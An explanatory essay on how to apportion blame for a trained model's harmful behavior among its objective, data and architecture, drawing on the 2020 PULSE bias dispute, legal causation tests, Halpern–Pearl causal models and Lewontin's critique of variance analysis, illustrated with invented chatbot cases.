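# Dividing responsibility for a model's learned misbehavior between its training objective, architecture and data

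## What is being blamed when a trained model misbehaves?

Most AI systems in use today, from image generators to chatbots, are machine-learning models, which are large collections of numbers that a training process has adjusted until the system's outputs score well on some measure. When such a model does harm, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice or misrepresenting people of one race, developers and critics usually blame what it was rewarded for, how its builders designed it, or what it learned from. These three act together, and changing any one of them would often have prevented the harm. That makes it hard to say how much blame each deserves, or whether the question has an answer.

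### How training produces a behavior

Training takes an objective, an architecture, data and a random seed, and produces a model. The objective is the quantity that training adjusts the model to improve, such as the accuracy of its next-word predictions or the scores that human raters give its answers. The architecture determines how many adjustable numbers, or parameters, the model has and how they connect. The data are the examples, labels, prompts and practice environments used in training. The random seed determines what is left to chance, chiefly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples.

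At first the parameters are random and the outputs are noise. The training program runs a small batch of examples through the model and computes the objective on the results. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would make the objective better or worse, and shifts each one a little in the better direction. A component called the optimizer determines the size and direction of these shifts. The program repeats this process many thousands of times, then saves the parameters. Researchers often call the architecture, objective and optimizer together the "learning algorithm", so training means applying a learning algorithm to a dataset.

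If a calculator rounds incorrectly, someone can find the line of code responsible and usually the person who wrote it. A learned behavior instead comes from the combination of objective, data and architecture that the developers chose, and it is spread over many parameters that no one set by hand. In most cases, blaming something for a learned behavior therefore means making a claim about these choices and what would have happened had they been different.

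### The 2020 dispute over a pixelated photograph

In June 2020 a program from Duke University set off a public argument among researchers over such claims. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a way of turning a tiny, blurry picture of a face into a sharp one. Many different sharp faces shrink to the same blurry picture, so a system that minimizes squared error, pixel by pixel, gets its best score by producing their average, which is a smear. PULSE instead searches the output of an existing face generator, StyleGAN, for a realistic face that matches the blurry picture when shrunk. The Duke team used StyleGAN as the chip company Nvidia had trained it, on 70,000 images from the photo site Flickr.

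On June 20 a Twitter user posted an image in which the program had turned a pixelated but easily recognizable Barack Obama into a white man. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) reported that the program also made the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez look white. The search criterion compares pixels and has no term for race, so this was a learned behavior in the sense above.

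Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied to the picture that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He wrote that StyleGAN had learned mostly from photographs of white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then technical co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, answered, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." LeCun replied that he hadn't done so and had meant this particular system. In messages collected by the online magazine The Gradient, he listed the causes of societal bias as the data, the features, the architecture, the objective function and how the system is deployed. He still held that data was the primary source in modern systems, which learn their own features from raw inputs. Maxim Raginsky, another researcher, called this a bold assertion that needed proof, since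 the emerging view of learning was that architecture, data, training algorithm and loss function interact.

LeCun ended a 17-message thread with a plea for unemotional discussion, which many readers took as condescension toward Gebru, a Black woman and an expert on the subject. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) reported that he left Twitter within days. Gebru's objection also went beyond technical causes. In a tutorial that VentureBeat quoted, she had said that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math," and that engineers could not ignore society's part in it.

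Other participants pointed to technical causes. El Mahdi El Mhamdi wrote that training on the whole American population with a squared-error loss would make almost everyone look white, while an absolute-error loss, which favors the median, might let more people look Black. He reported no experiment, and his claim about absolute error is doubtful because, where most faces are white, the median probably lies among the white faces too. The artist Mario Klingemann kept the StyleGAN model but changed the search, and got more varied faces from the same pixelated image of Obama. Clark (2020) cautioned in *Import AI 202* that Klingemann's setup did not use exactly the same components as PULSE.

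Menon and colleagues then tested their own search by moving it to different regions of StyleGAN's space of possible faces and restarting it from many random points. Neither change seemed to have an effect. They also checked whether the search failed more often for some groups. It found a matching face for 79.2% of Black subjects, 83.4% of white subjects and 90.2% of Latino subjects, and they judged these differences unlikely to be the main cause. That left StyleGAN as the remaining explanation, and they cited a count by other researchers in which 72.6% of its faces were white and 10.1% Black. But StyleGAN is itself a trained model, so the same question arises about its own objective, architecture and data.

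A year later, *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) reported a better test, using a generator trained on images that were 80% dogs and 20% cats. PULSE turned 80% of the cats into dogs and only 2% of the dogs into cats. When cats were the 80% majority, it turned 1% of the cats into dogs and 98% of the dogs into cats. LeCun's prediction about Senegal was therefore right in kind. But on the original dog-heavy data, a different reconstruction method, posterior sampling, made about as many mistakes on dogs as on cats, so his critics were also right that the data was not the only cause.

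The arithmetic behind this is short. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and suppose that even the most cat-like blurry image is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The probability that this image shows a dog is then

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

Suppose 80% of the animals in the training data are dogs, and a program is given an unclear image that has a two-in-three chance of showing a dog. A program that always picks the likelier animal will output a dog every time for images like this, so an 80% majority in the data becomes a 100% majority in the results. If the data had equal numbers of cats and dogs, the same image would have only a one-in-three chance of showing a dog, and the program would output a cat. Posterior sampling, which picks each animal at random in proportion to its probability, outputs a cat a third of the time even with the skewed data. The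 harm occurs only when the data is skewed and the program always chooses the likelier answer.

With human faces, the effect of the data also depends on the method. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer et al., 2024) compared five methods, including PULSE, using a racially balanced dataset and a subset skewed like common face collections. The skew made most methods less fair, but by very different amounts. One diffusion-based method was the closest to fair with balanced data and the least fair with skewed data, while posterior sampling hardly changed. None of the five was fair by the study's statistical tests.

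PULSE runs its search after training has ended, so the possible causes of misbehavior include choices about how people use a finished model. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) shows that another such choice, truncation, worsened the racial imbalance in the output of a later StyleGAN. Truncation is a setting that makes a generator's images more typical and less varied.

### Hooker's argument

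The following spring, Sara Hooker's *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (2021) made the best-known case against blaming data alone. Hooker disputed the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset, arguing that a trained model can amplify that bias and that some designs amplify it more than others. Repairing the data is also difficult, because developers must know in advance which sensitive features cause the trouble and have complete labels for those features and for everything that could stand in for them. If design contributes to the harm, changing it may be easier than repairing the data.

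Two of Hooker's examples are the length of training and the use of differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit how much any single training example can influence the model. Both choices can change accuracy for groups that the data underrepresents. It makes sense that limiting each example's influence would reduce accuracy most where examples are few. These cases show that design matters, but not that data matters less, because the groups harmed are those the dataset contains little about.

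LeCun's own remedy had raised a related problem. He proposed showing the model every category equally often during training, and Alex Rubinsteyn replied that this was also an algorithmic choice. Their exchange suggests how hard it can be to separate the data from the rest of training.

### Cause, amount and accountability

Much of the 2020 quarrel makes more sense when three questions are separated. The first is whether a given factor was a cause of the harm, which has a yes-or-no answer. The second is how much difference the factor made, which is a quantity, such as a number of percentage points. The third is who should answer for the harm, which has to be a person or an organization because a dataset cannot apologize or pay compensation. LeCun was mostly talking about causes and their size, while Gebru was talking in large part about people and institutions.

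Stinson (2025) argues in *Fuck the Algorithm* that where a bias sits in a system is a separate question from who bears moral or legal responsibility for it. In one of her examples, which involves no machine learning, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020 and then did not hire enough teachers in time. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. The alphabetical rule and the slow hiring both caused the delay, but whether anyone was negligent depends on whether the boards should have foreseen it, which Stinson considers hard to say. The example also counts against treating every such harm as a data problem, because fixing the data would have meant changing the children's surnames.

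The same separation applies to PULSE. The Duke researchers told The Register (*Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases*, 2020) that they had checked their program on a celebrity dataset that was about 90% white, and so had missed the problem. Deborah Raji, a researcher in AI accountability, called the failure to test on people of color negligence. Her charge depends on what the researchers should have checked, not on whether the data or the search made the larger difference. Nvidia, which trained the generator, would face a different kind of charge.

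### Reference versions

When we say that the data caused a harm, we are comparing the actual model with one trained on different data. A model must have some data and some architecture, so "without this factor" has to mean "with something else in its place". That replacement is the factor's reference version. *Who's responsible?* (Yona, Ghorbani and Zou, 2021), a formal study that took up the PULSE dispute, frames the rival accusations as comparisons of this kind: the data are responsible if a more representative dataset would have done better, and the algorithm is at fault if a variant of it would have done better on the same data.

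LeCun's dataset from Senegal was a reference version for the data, and Klingemann's altered search was one for the method. The choice of reference version affects the conclusion. The Verge pointed out that a face dataset matching the population of the United Kingdom would still be mostly white. Someone who used that dataset as the reference might conclude that the data had made little difference to PULSE, but might conclude that it had made a great difference if the reference had equal numbers from every group.

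### Two invented cases

A small example will serve for comparing the methods of dividing responsibility. All its numbers are invented. A company trains a chatbot and measures how often it gives a harmful answer to a fixed set of test questions. Three factors may have contributed, and each has a harmful version, which the company used, and a reference version:

- The objective, O, rewards answers for pleasing users. Its reference version also penalizes false claims.
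- The data, D, include examples of dangerous medical advice. The reference version is the same dataset without them.
- The architecture, A, is a large network. Its reference version is a smaller one.

"Harmful version" is only a label for the version of each factor that the company used. A large network, for example, need not be harmful in itself. Three factors with two versions each make eight possible models. The table shows the harmful-answer rate of each model, averaged over many random seeds so that chance differences between training runs average out.

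| Factors in their harmful version | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| O only | 0% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 10% |
| A only | 0% | 0% |
| O and D | 0% | 20% |
| O and A | 0% | 0% |
| D and A | 0% | 10% |
| O, D and A | 40% | 40% |

In Case 1 the harm appears only when all three harmful versions are present. In Case 2 the harmful data alone produce a rate of 10%. Adding the harmful objective doubles the rate to 20%, and adding the large network as well raises it to 40%. The objective and the network each have no effect alone, and adding the network to the harmful data without the harmful objective also changes nothing. Factors interact when the effect of one depends on the state of another, as they do here. The separate effects of the three factors in Case 2 add up to 10 points, but together the factors raise the rate by 40.

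## Which factors count as causes under the but-for and NESS tests?

Courts usually have to decide whether something was a cause of a harm before they can order anyone to pay for it, so lawyers have developed tests for causation. These tests apply to trained models with little change.

### The but-for test

A factor passes the but-for test if the outcome would not have occurred without it. In *‘Material contribution’ after Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board*, Bailey (2018) calls this the normal test for factual causation in English negligence law. Robertson (2009) describes applying it by imagining the defendant's conduct corrected just enough to stop being negligent, with nothing else changed, and asking whether the victim would probably have escaped the injury. The corrected conduct serves the same purpose as a reference version.

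Courts have to imagine what would have happened otherwise. The legal scholars Wright and Puppe (2016) object in *Causation* that this invites speculation. For example, a court would have to guess whether a driver going ten miles over the speed limit would otherwise have driven at the limit or been playing golf. Someone investigating a trained model can do better, at least when retraining is affordable, by choosing a reference version and measuring what happens. The table of eight models already gives these results for the two invented cases.

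In Case 1, the company's chatbot gives harmful answers 40% of the time. The rate is 0% if any one factor is changed, whether to the reference version of the objective, the reference version of the data, or the smaller network. All three factors therefore pass the test and count as causes, but the test provides no way to rank them.

In Case 2, replacing the objective lowers the rate from 40% to 10%, replacing the data lowers it to 0%, and replacing the network lowers it to 20%. Which factors pass the but-for test depends on the outcome we want to explain, because the test needs an outcome that either happens or doesn't. Suppose the company forbids releasing any chatbot with a rate above 15%. The network is not a but-for cause of breaking that limit, since replacing it would still leave the rate at 20%.

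| Outcome to explain in Case 2 | Objective | Data | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some harmful answers | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| A rate above 15% | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| A rate of 40% | Cause | Cause | Cause |

The three reductions are not the factors' shares of the harm, because they overlap. They are 30, 40 and 20 points, which add up to 90, but there are only 40 points to explain. The harmful data alone produce 10 points, which disappear only when the data are replaced. Another 10 points need both the data and the objective, so they disappear when either is replaced, and the sum counts them twice. The last 20 points need all three factors, so the sum counts them three times. The total is therefore 10 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 90. In Case 1 all 40 points need all three factors, so the reductions add up to 3 × 40 = 120.

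### Two datasets that are each sufficient

The but-for test fails when an outcome has more causes than are needed to produce it. Suppose the objective and network are as in Case 1, but the dangerous medical advice comes from two datasets, one of forum posts and one of blog articles. The rate is 40% with either dataset alone or both together, and 0% with neither.

If the company cleans only the forum dataset or only the blog dataset, the rate stays at 40% because the other dataset is enough to produce it. Neither dataset passes the but-for test, although cleaning both would end the harm. A developer who cleaned one dataset at a time might wrongly conclude that the data did not contribute to the harm.

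*The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* (West) gives the example of two hunters who shoot a hill-walker at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the walker, so neither is a but-for cause of the death. Lawyers and philosophers call this overdetermination. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) mention a case in which five people each put a drop of poison in someone's coffee and three drops are enough to kill. Harmful training examples may often be like those drops. If a dataset contains thousands of similar ones, removing any single example will probably change nothing.

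The two datasets together pass the but-for test if we treat them as a single factor, "the data". That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the data mattered, but it doesn't help if different suppliers sold the datasets and each blames the other's.

### The NESS test

Under the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed a nearly identical test in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*, and Richard Wright gave the test its present form in a 1985 article. Wright and Puppe trace the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that an effect follows from a whole set of conditions rather than a single event.

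For the chatbot with two contaminated datasets, the test works like this:

1. List the conditions that actually held. These are the forum dataset, the blog dataset, the objective that rewards pleasing users, and the large network.
2. Find a set of them that is sufficient for the 40% rate. The forum dataset, the objective and the network form such a set, because together they produce the rate whether or not the blog dataset is contaminated.
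3. Remove the forum dataset from the set. The objective and the network are not sufficient by themselves, since the rate is 0% when both datasets are clean. The forum dataset was therefore necessary to the set, and it is a cause.
4. Do the same for the blog dataset, using a set that contains the blog dataset, the objective and the network. It is a cause too.

Leaving the blog dataset out of the set in step 2 means only that this set does not rely on it, even though the company did use it. NESS requires what Wright calls weak necessity, meaning that the factor is necessary to at least one sufficient set. The but-for test requires strong necessity, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without the factor. In the coffee case, any three of the five drops form a sufficient set, and each drop belongs to several such sets, so all five are causes under NESS.

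In Cases 1 and 2, the NESS and but-for tests give the same answers. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, states NESS mathematically and proves that every but-for cause is also a NESS cause. The two tests therefore differ only when something else would have brought about the outcome anyway.

Courts have been slow to adopt the NESS test. Bailey noted in 2018 that no one had yet argued for it before the English courts. But Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept it and that courts that know of it increasingly do too.

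### Preemption

Sometimes one cause prevents another from taking effect, which philosophers call preemption. In an example Beckers uses, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot killed the victim, but it is not a but-for cause because the supervisor would have fired without it.

Training could involve backups of the same kind. Suppose the company's software trains the chatbot on the forum dataset and uses the blog dataset only if the forum dataset fails to download. The download works, and the chatbot's harmful-answer rate is 40%. Without the forum dataset, the software would have used the blog dataset and the rate would have been the same. The forum dataset therefore fails the but-for test, even though it is the only contaminated data the chatbot trained on.

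NESS is meant to give the natural answer here. The forum dataset, the objective and the network form a sufficient set, and the set would not be sufficient without the forum dataset. The blog dataset could have contributed only if the software had trained on it, and it never did. Wright and Puppe give the same explanation for a fire that reaches a house after another fire has already burned it down, because the later fire could have destroyed the house only on the condition that it was still standing.

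### Objections to NESS

This explanation assumes that we know when a set of conditions is sufficient. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, argues that NESS does not define "sufficient". In one example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison acts. Together, the poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for Pamela's death, but the drinking alone does not. Under NESS, Claire's poisoning therefore seems to be a cause of Pamela's death, even though David's shot killed her.

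Wright had already answered that poison kills only someone who is alive when it takes effect, so the set must include that condition, and Pamela did not meet it. Halpern replies that adding the condition makes the set no more sufficient, because once Pamela has drunk the tea, either she is alive when the poison acts and dies of it, or she is already dead. He also sees no clear place to stop adding conditions, such as that Pamela is not immune and that no one has given her an antidote.

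Fumerton and Kress distinguish lawful sufficiency from causal sufficiency. Conditions are lawfully sufficient for an outcome if the outcome follows logically from them and the laws of nature. This is too weak for causation. A flagpole's height follows from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not cause the height. Lawful sufficiency also gives the wrong answer in cases of preemption. Requiring causal sufficiency would exclude such cases, but the test might then be circular, because we would be explaining causes in terms of a kind of sufficiency that we can recognize only if we already understand causation.

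Wright told them in conversation that he had meant causal sufficiency. In a later defense, which Beckers quotes, he explained it through causal laws, which have an "if" part and a "then" part. A set is causally sufficient when it meets every condition in the "if" part. People learn these laws from experience. The laws run in only one direction, so a flagpole's height can cause the length of its shadow but not the reverse. The "if" part also contains no superfluous conditions. A law about poison would list being alive among its conditions, so the poisoned tea would not satisfy it even though Pamela ends up dead.

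This reply doesn't explain what a causal law is in general, which is a gap if the aim is to define causation. The gap matters much less to someone investigating a chatbot, who needs to know what each combination of objective, data and architecture produces and can find out by retraining. Without such experiments, NESS is of little use, because no one can tell which sets of conditions were sufficient.

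Fumerton and Kress also doubt that NESS can handle causes that only make an outcome more likely, since no set of conditions then guarantees the outcome. The invented cases avoid this problem because their rates are averages over many random seeds. For a single training run, we could list the seed as one more condition. But the seed would then count as a cause if a different seed would have prevented the harm, and we would learn little from that because the seed is an arbitrary number.

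### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes by means of equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. Let O, D and A equal 1 when the objective, data and architecture are in their harmful versions and 0 when they are in their reference versions. Let H equal 1 if the rate is 40%. Case 1 is then

H = min(O, D, A),

because H equals 1 only when all three factors do. For the two datasets, write F = 1 if the forum dataset is contaminated and B = 1 if the blog dataset is. With the objective and the network held fixed,

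H = max(F, B),

because one contaminated dataset is enough.

As Halpern explains it, a factor is a cause if three conditions hold:

- The factor and the outcome both actually occurred.
- There is some setting of the other variables, called a contingency, under which changing the factor would remove the outcome. With the factor unchanged, the outcome must still occur under this contingency, even if we put any variables on the path from the factor to the outcome back to their actual values.
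- The factor includes nothing superfluous. If dropping a match caused a forest fire, "dropping a match and sneezing" does not count as a cause.

In Case 1 no contingency is needed, because changing any one factor removes the harm. With the two datasets, we consider the contingency in which the blog dataset is clean, so B = 0. The harm then depends on the forum dataset, which is therefore a cause. The blog dataset is also a cause, by the same reasoning.

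The rule about the path deals with preemption. For the software that keeps the blog dataset as a backup, we add a variable T, which equals 1 if the model actually trains on contaminated blog articles:

T = B × (1 − F) and H = max(F, T).

To test the blog dataset, we set F to 0. The software then trains on the blog articles, and the harm depends on them. But T was actually 0, and if we restore that value, the harm disappears even though the blog dataset is still contaminated. The blog dataset therefore fails the second condition and is not a cause, while the forum dataset passes the test.

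If we had left T out and written H = max(F, B), both datasets would have counted as causes. Halpern considers this dependence on the causal model an advantage, because it turns a disagreement about causes into one about which causal model describes the situation better. For a chatbot, we could settle at least this disagreement by checking the training logs to see whether the software ever used the blog articles.

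Whether a factor counts as a cause also depends on the values that other variables can take. Halpern discusses a case from Wright in which one defendant releases 15 units of effluent, another releases 13, and 14 are enough to cause an injury. If the larger polluter could only have released 15 units or none, the 13 units are not a cause, because they make no difference in either case. If it could also have released 4, they are a cause, because 4 units are harmless alone and 17 are not. Similarly, if two datasets contain 15,000 and 13,000 harmful examples and 14,000 are enough to cause the misbehavior, whether the smaller dataset is a cause would depend on whether the reference versions of the larger one include a partly cleaned one.

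Beckers uses similar equations to improve NESS. His formal version allows causes to form chains, which sometimes leads to strange results. Suppose the forum dataset fails to download, so the software trains on the blog articles instead and the chatbot becomes harmful. The failed download led to the switch and the switch led to the harm, so the absence of the forum posts counts as a cause, even though their presence would have done the same harm. Beckers calls this kind of result unacceptable. His "counterfactual NESS" definition also requires that some alternative to the factor would not have led to the outcome along the same path or any part of it. The blog articles meet this requirement, but the missing forum posts do not, because having them would have led to the harm more directly.

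### Degrees of responsibility

All of these definitions give yes-or-no answers. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn Halpern and Pearl's definition into a number. A factor is critical if changing it alone would remove the outcome. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the factor critical. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

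Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is critical, so k = 0 and each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes critical, so k = 5 and each has degree 1/6. In Case 1, every factor is critical and has degree 1. With two contaminated datasets, we must clean one before the other becomes critical, so each has degree 1/2.

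| Situation | k | Degree of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three factors in Case 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Two contaminated datasets | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Five drops of poison, three needed | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Eleven votes in an 11–0 win | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |

These degrees show how close the outcome came to depending on each factor, not each factor's share of the outcome. Any number of factors can be equally close, so the degrees need not add up to 1. The two datasets' degrees do add up to 1, but the objective and the network in that example are also critical, and including them brings the total to 3. Chockler and Halpern point out that the single voter in a 1–0 election and each winning voter in a 100–99 election all have degree 1, although responsibility seems more spread out in the larger election. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

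The size of a contribution makes no difference either. In another example from Chockler and Halpern, a porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses under two people's garbage, 900 pounds from one and 100 from the other. They give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which appears to be a mistake. Removing either load would have prevented the collapse, so by their definition both people have degree 1. They suggest weighting the variables to reflect the intuition that the person with 900 pounds is more responsible, but their weighted formula also gives both people 1, because no other load has to change.

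Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations a person considers possible. Suppose spraying a field with insecticide raises a neighbor's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and the neighbor catches one. Of every 30 such colds, 20 would have happened anyway, so the spraying's degree of blame is 1/3.

We can apply the same method to a single harmful answer in Case 2 if we assume that adding a harmful factor never makes a harmful answer harmless. Of every 40 harmful answers, all 40 depend on the data, 30 on the objective and 20 on the network. For someone who knows only these rates, the degrees of blame are 1, 3/4 and 1/2. These degrees rank the factors but add up to 2.25, for the same reason that the reductions of 40, 30 and 20 points added up to 90. In Case 1, all three factors would have a degree of 1. Halpern was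 already working on another definition, based on the Shapley value, to distinguish cases like the 1–0 and 100–99 elections.

### When every factor was necessary

In Case 1, the choice of definition makes no difference, because every but-for cause is also a cause under NESS, Beckers's version of NESS, and Halpern and Pearl's definition. If the table is correct, the objective, the data and the architecture were therefore all causes of the harm. This refutes any claim that the data alone were to blame, or that the data had nothing to do with it. The tests can also rule out a factor, as in Case 2, where they show that the network did not cause the breach of the 15% limit.

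The but-for and NESS tests give no reason to single out one necessary factor as "the" cause. Mill thought there was no scientific basis for doing so, and that people choose according to their purposes. Halpern's example is a drunk 18-year-old who dies in a single-vehicle accident. Many people would blame the drinking, while a road engineer might look at the road. The chatbot's harmful answers also depended on the company's electricity supply and its decision to build a chatbot, but we left these out of the table because no one was proposing to change them. Claiming that the data mattered more than the network in Case 1 would require a way to measure how much each contributed, and some philosophers deny that causation comes in degrees.

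## Can one outcome be divided among causes that interact?

The geneticist Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974) that when causes interact, we can't divide a single event into amounts due to each. In Lewontin's example, two people build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Similarly, it makes no sense to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

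Case 1 resembles the second wall, because the harm occurs only when all three factors are present. In Case 2, the harmful data alone produce 10 of the 40 points, so we can count those points like bricks, but the other 30 depend on combinations of factors.

### Forces, genes and training

Physicists divide some outcomes among joint causes. The philosopher Sober (2010) opens *Apportioning causal responsibility*, an essay from 1988, by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force without reference to electric charge, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges. The two forces add. If both act in the same direction, and gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 3 meters per second squared and electricity alone by 2, the total is 5 and gravity contributes 60% of it.

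Sober distinguishes how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made. For the particle, the two amounts are equal, because removing gravity would lower the acceleration by the 3 units that gravity contributes. For genes and environment, only the second question has an answer. No law gives a plant's height from its genes alone, but we can compare the heights of two breeds in the same soil.

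The answers can also conflict, as in cases of preemption. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, retells Sober's example of Sherlock Holmes shooting Moriarty while Watson stands ready to shoot if Holmes does not. Holmes's shot alone killed Moriarty but made no difference to whether he died.

Training resembles the genes more than the forces. To adjust a parameter, the training program multiplies two quantities: how much the objective would change if the model's output changed, and how much the output would change if the parameter changed. The objective determines the first quantity, the architecture shapes the second, and both depend on the training example. We cannot divide the product into a part from the objective and a part from the architecture, just as we cannot divide a rectangle's area between its length and its width. Factors also multiply in a formula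 researchers have derived for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The effects of parts of a single factor, such as individual examples in the training data, sometimes do add. In the simplest form of training, the adjustment to the parameters from a batch of examples is the average of the adjustments that each example would produce, so we can divide it exactly among the examples. But this division doesn't carry over to the finished model, because each later adjustment starts from parameters that the earlier ones have changed.

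### Dividing the variation between runs

Biologists have long avoided this problem with the analysis of variance, which divides the variation in height across many plants rather than the height of one plant. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the method splits it into a part for each factor and a part for their interaction.

Suppose the company trains many chatbots, all with the large network. The harmful-answer rate is 40% if both the objective and the data are harmful, and 0% otherwise, as in Case 1. Half the runs use the harmful objective, and half of each group use the harmful data. The calculation is as follows:

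1. A quarter of the runs have a rate of 40% and the rest 0%, so the mean is 10%. The variance is (30² + 3 × 10²) / 4 = 300.
2. Runs with the harmful objective average 20%, and runs with the reference objective average 0%. Both averages are 10 points from the mean, so the objective explains 10² = 100 of the variance.
3. The data explain another 100, by the same calculation.
4. The remaining 100 is the interaction. If the two effects simply added, the rate would be 30% with both harmful versions, 10% with one and −10% with neither. The actual rates are 40%, 0% and 0%, each 10 points away.

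The objective, the data and their interaction thus each explain a third of the variance. If 90% of the runs instead use the harmful objective, while half still use the harmful data, the mean rises to 18% and the variance to 396. Runs with harmful data average 36% and the others 0%, so the data explain 18² = 324, or about 82% of the variance. The objective and the interaction each explain 36, or about 9%.

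| Runs with harmful objective | Runs with harmful data | Objective | Data | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Training works the same way in every row. A company that always rewards pleasing answers would find that the data explain everything, while a company that never cleans its data would find that the objective does, and both could be studying identical harmful chatbots. Lewontin calls the analysis "local" because its results depend on which genes and environments are common in the population.

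When all three factors of Case 1 vary and each harmful version appears in half the runs, each factor alone explains one seventh of the variance. The interactions explain the other four sevenths, which the method does not divide among the factors.

A factor's share also does not measure how much variation would disappear if the factor stopped varying, as Lewontin shows. In the first row of the table, the objective explains 100 of the 300 units of variance. If the company used the harmful objective for every run, half the runs would have a rate of 40% and half 0%, and the variance would rise to 400. If it used the reference objective for every run, the variance would fall to zero.

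Lewontin was writing during a dispute over IQ. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen had based an argument on the high heritability of IQ (the share of its variance that genes explain). Many people took high heritability to mean that better schooling could do little. Lewontin replied that a trait can be 100% heritable and still change completely when the environment changes. A developer would make the same mistake if they concluded from the 82% figure that changing the objective would achieve little. In a chatbot with both harmful versions, changing the objective would remove all the harm.

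If we have to guess the rate of one of the company's runs, picked at random, learning which data it used reduces our expected squared error by 82%. This doesn't mean that the data produced 82% of the harm in any particular chatbot.

Lewontin allowed one exception. If changing the data always altered the rate by the same number of points, whatever the objective, the analysis would give that number for any mix of runs, although the percentages of variance would still depend on the mix. Otherwise he recommended studying the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The table of eight chatbots is of this kind. Lewontin considered such tables impossible to obtain for complex human traits because no one can raise the same genotype in several environments, but a developer that can afford it can retrain a model under different conditions.

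### Northcott's measure of causal strength

Robert Northcott, a philosopher, agrees with much of this criticism but thinks we can still measure the strength of a cause in an individual case. Northcott's formula is

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W),

where E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the actual state of the cause, C₀ is a chosen alternative and W is everything else, which stays the same. In the terms used for the chatbot, C₀ is the reference version. The formula gives the size of the but-for effect, which is 40 points for every factor in Case 1.

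As with the but-for reductions, the strengths add up to 120 points, more than the 40 points of harm. Northcott sees no paradox here, because the combined strength of several causes is calculated separately and never exceeds the whole effect. In Case 1, replacing all three factors together also lowers the rate by 40 points. This resolves the apparent contradiction, but it also means that the individual strengths are not shares of the harm.

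The measure works well for choosing what to change. In one of Northcott's examples, a farmer gets a yield of 4 from an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant. A new greenhouse would raise the yield to 6, and a new strain would raise it to 8, but both together would lower it to 2. The farmer can afford only one, and should buy the new strain. Yet the analysis of variance attributes more of the variation to the greenhouse. The strain appears to have no effect, because each strain yields an average of 5 across the two greenhouses. These averages are distorted because they include the new strain in the new greenhouse, a combination the farmer would never use.

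Northcott also explains why dividing a plant's height between genes and environment seems senseless. In another example, a corn plant of an expensive strain, treated with the best fertilizer, grows to 145 cm. Without genes or without an environment, it would not have grown at all, so each has a strength of 145 cm. But we can say which factor matters more once we specify the alternatives. The fertilizer added 45 cm compared with the average of two cheaper ones, while the strain added only 7.5 cm compared with the average of two cheaper strains.

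The same applies to a chatbot and its reference versions. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, accepts that no single set of alternatives is the correct one. Suppose a half-cleaned dataset would have lowered the rate in Case 1 from 40% to 25%. The data then have a strength of 15 points relative to that version and 40 points relative to the fully cleaned one. Both figures are correct, but neither is the data's share of the harm.

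### Contributions to a joint cause

Alex Kaiserman defends a different view of degrees, on which causation is all-or-nothing, because a factor either was or was not among the joint causes of an outcome, but some joint causes can contribute more than others. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) explain this view in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* with two people, Alice and Bob, who together surround a tree. Neither surrounds it alone, so it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to the surrounding.

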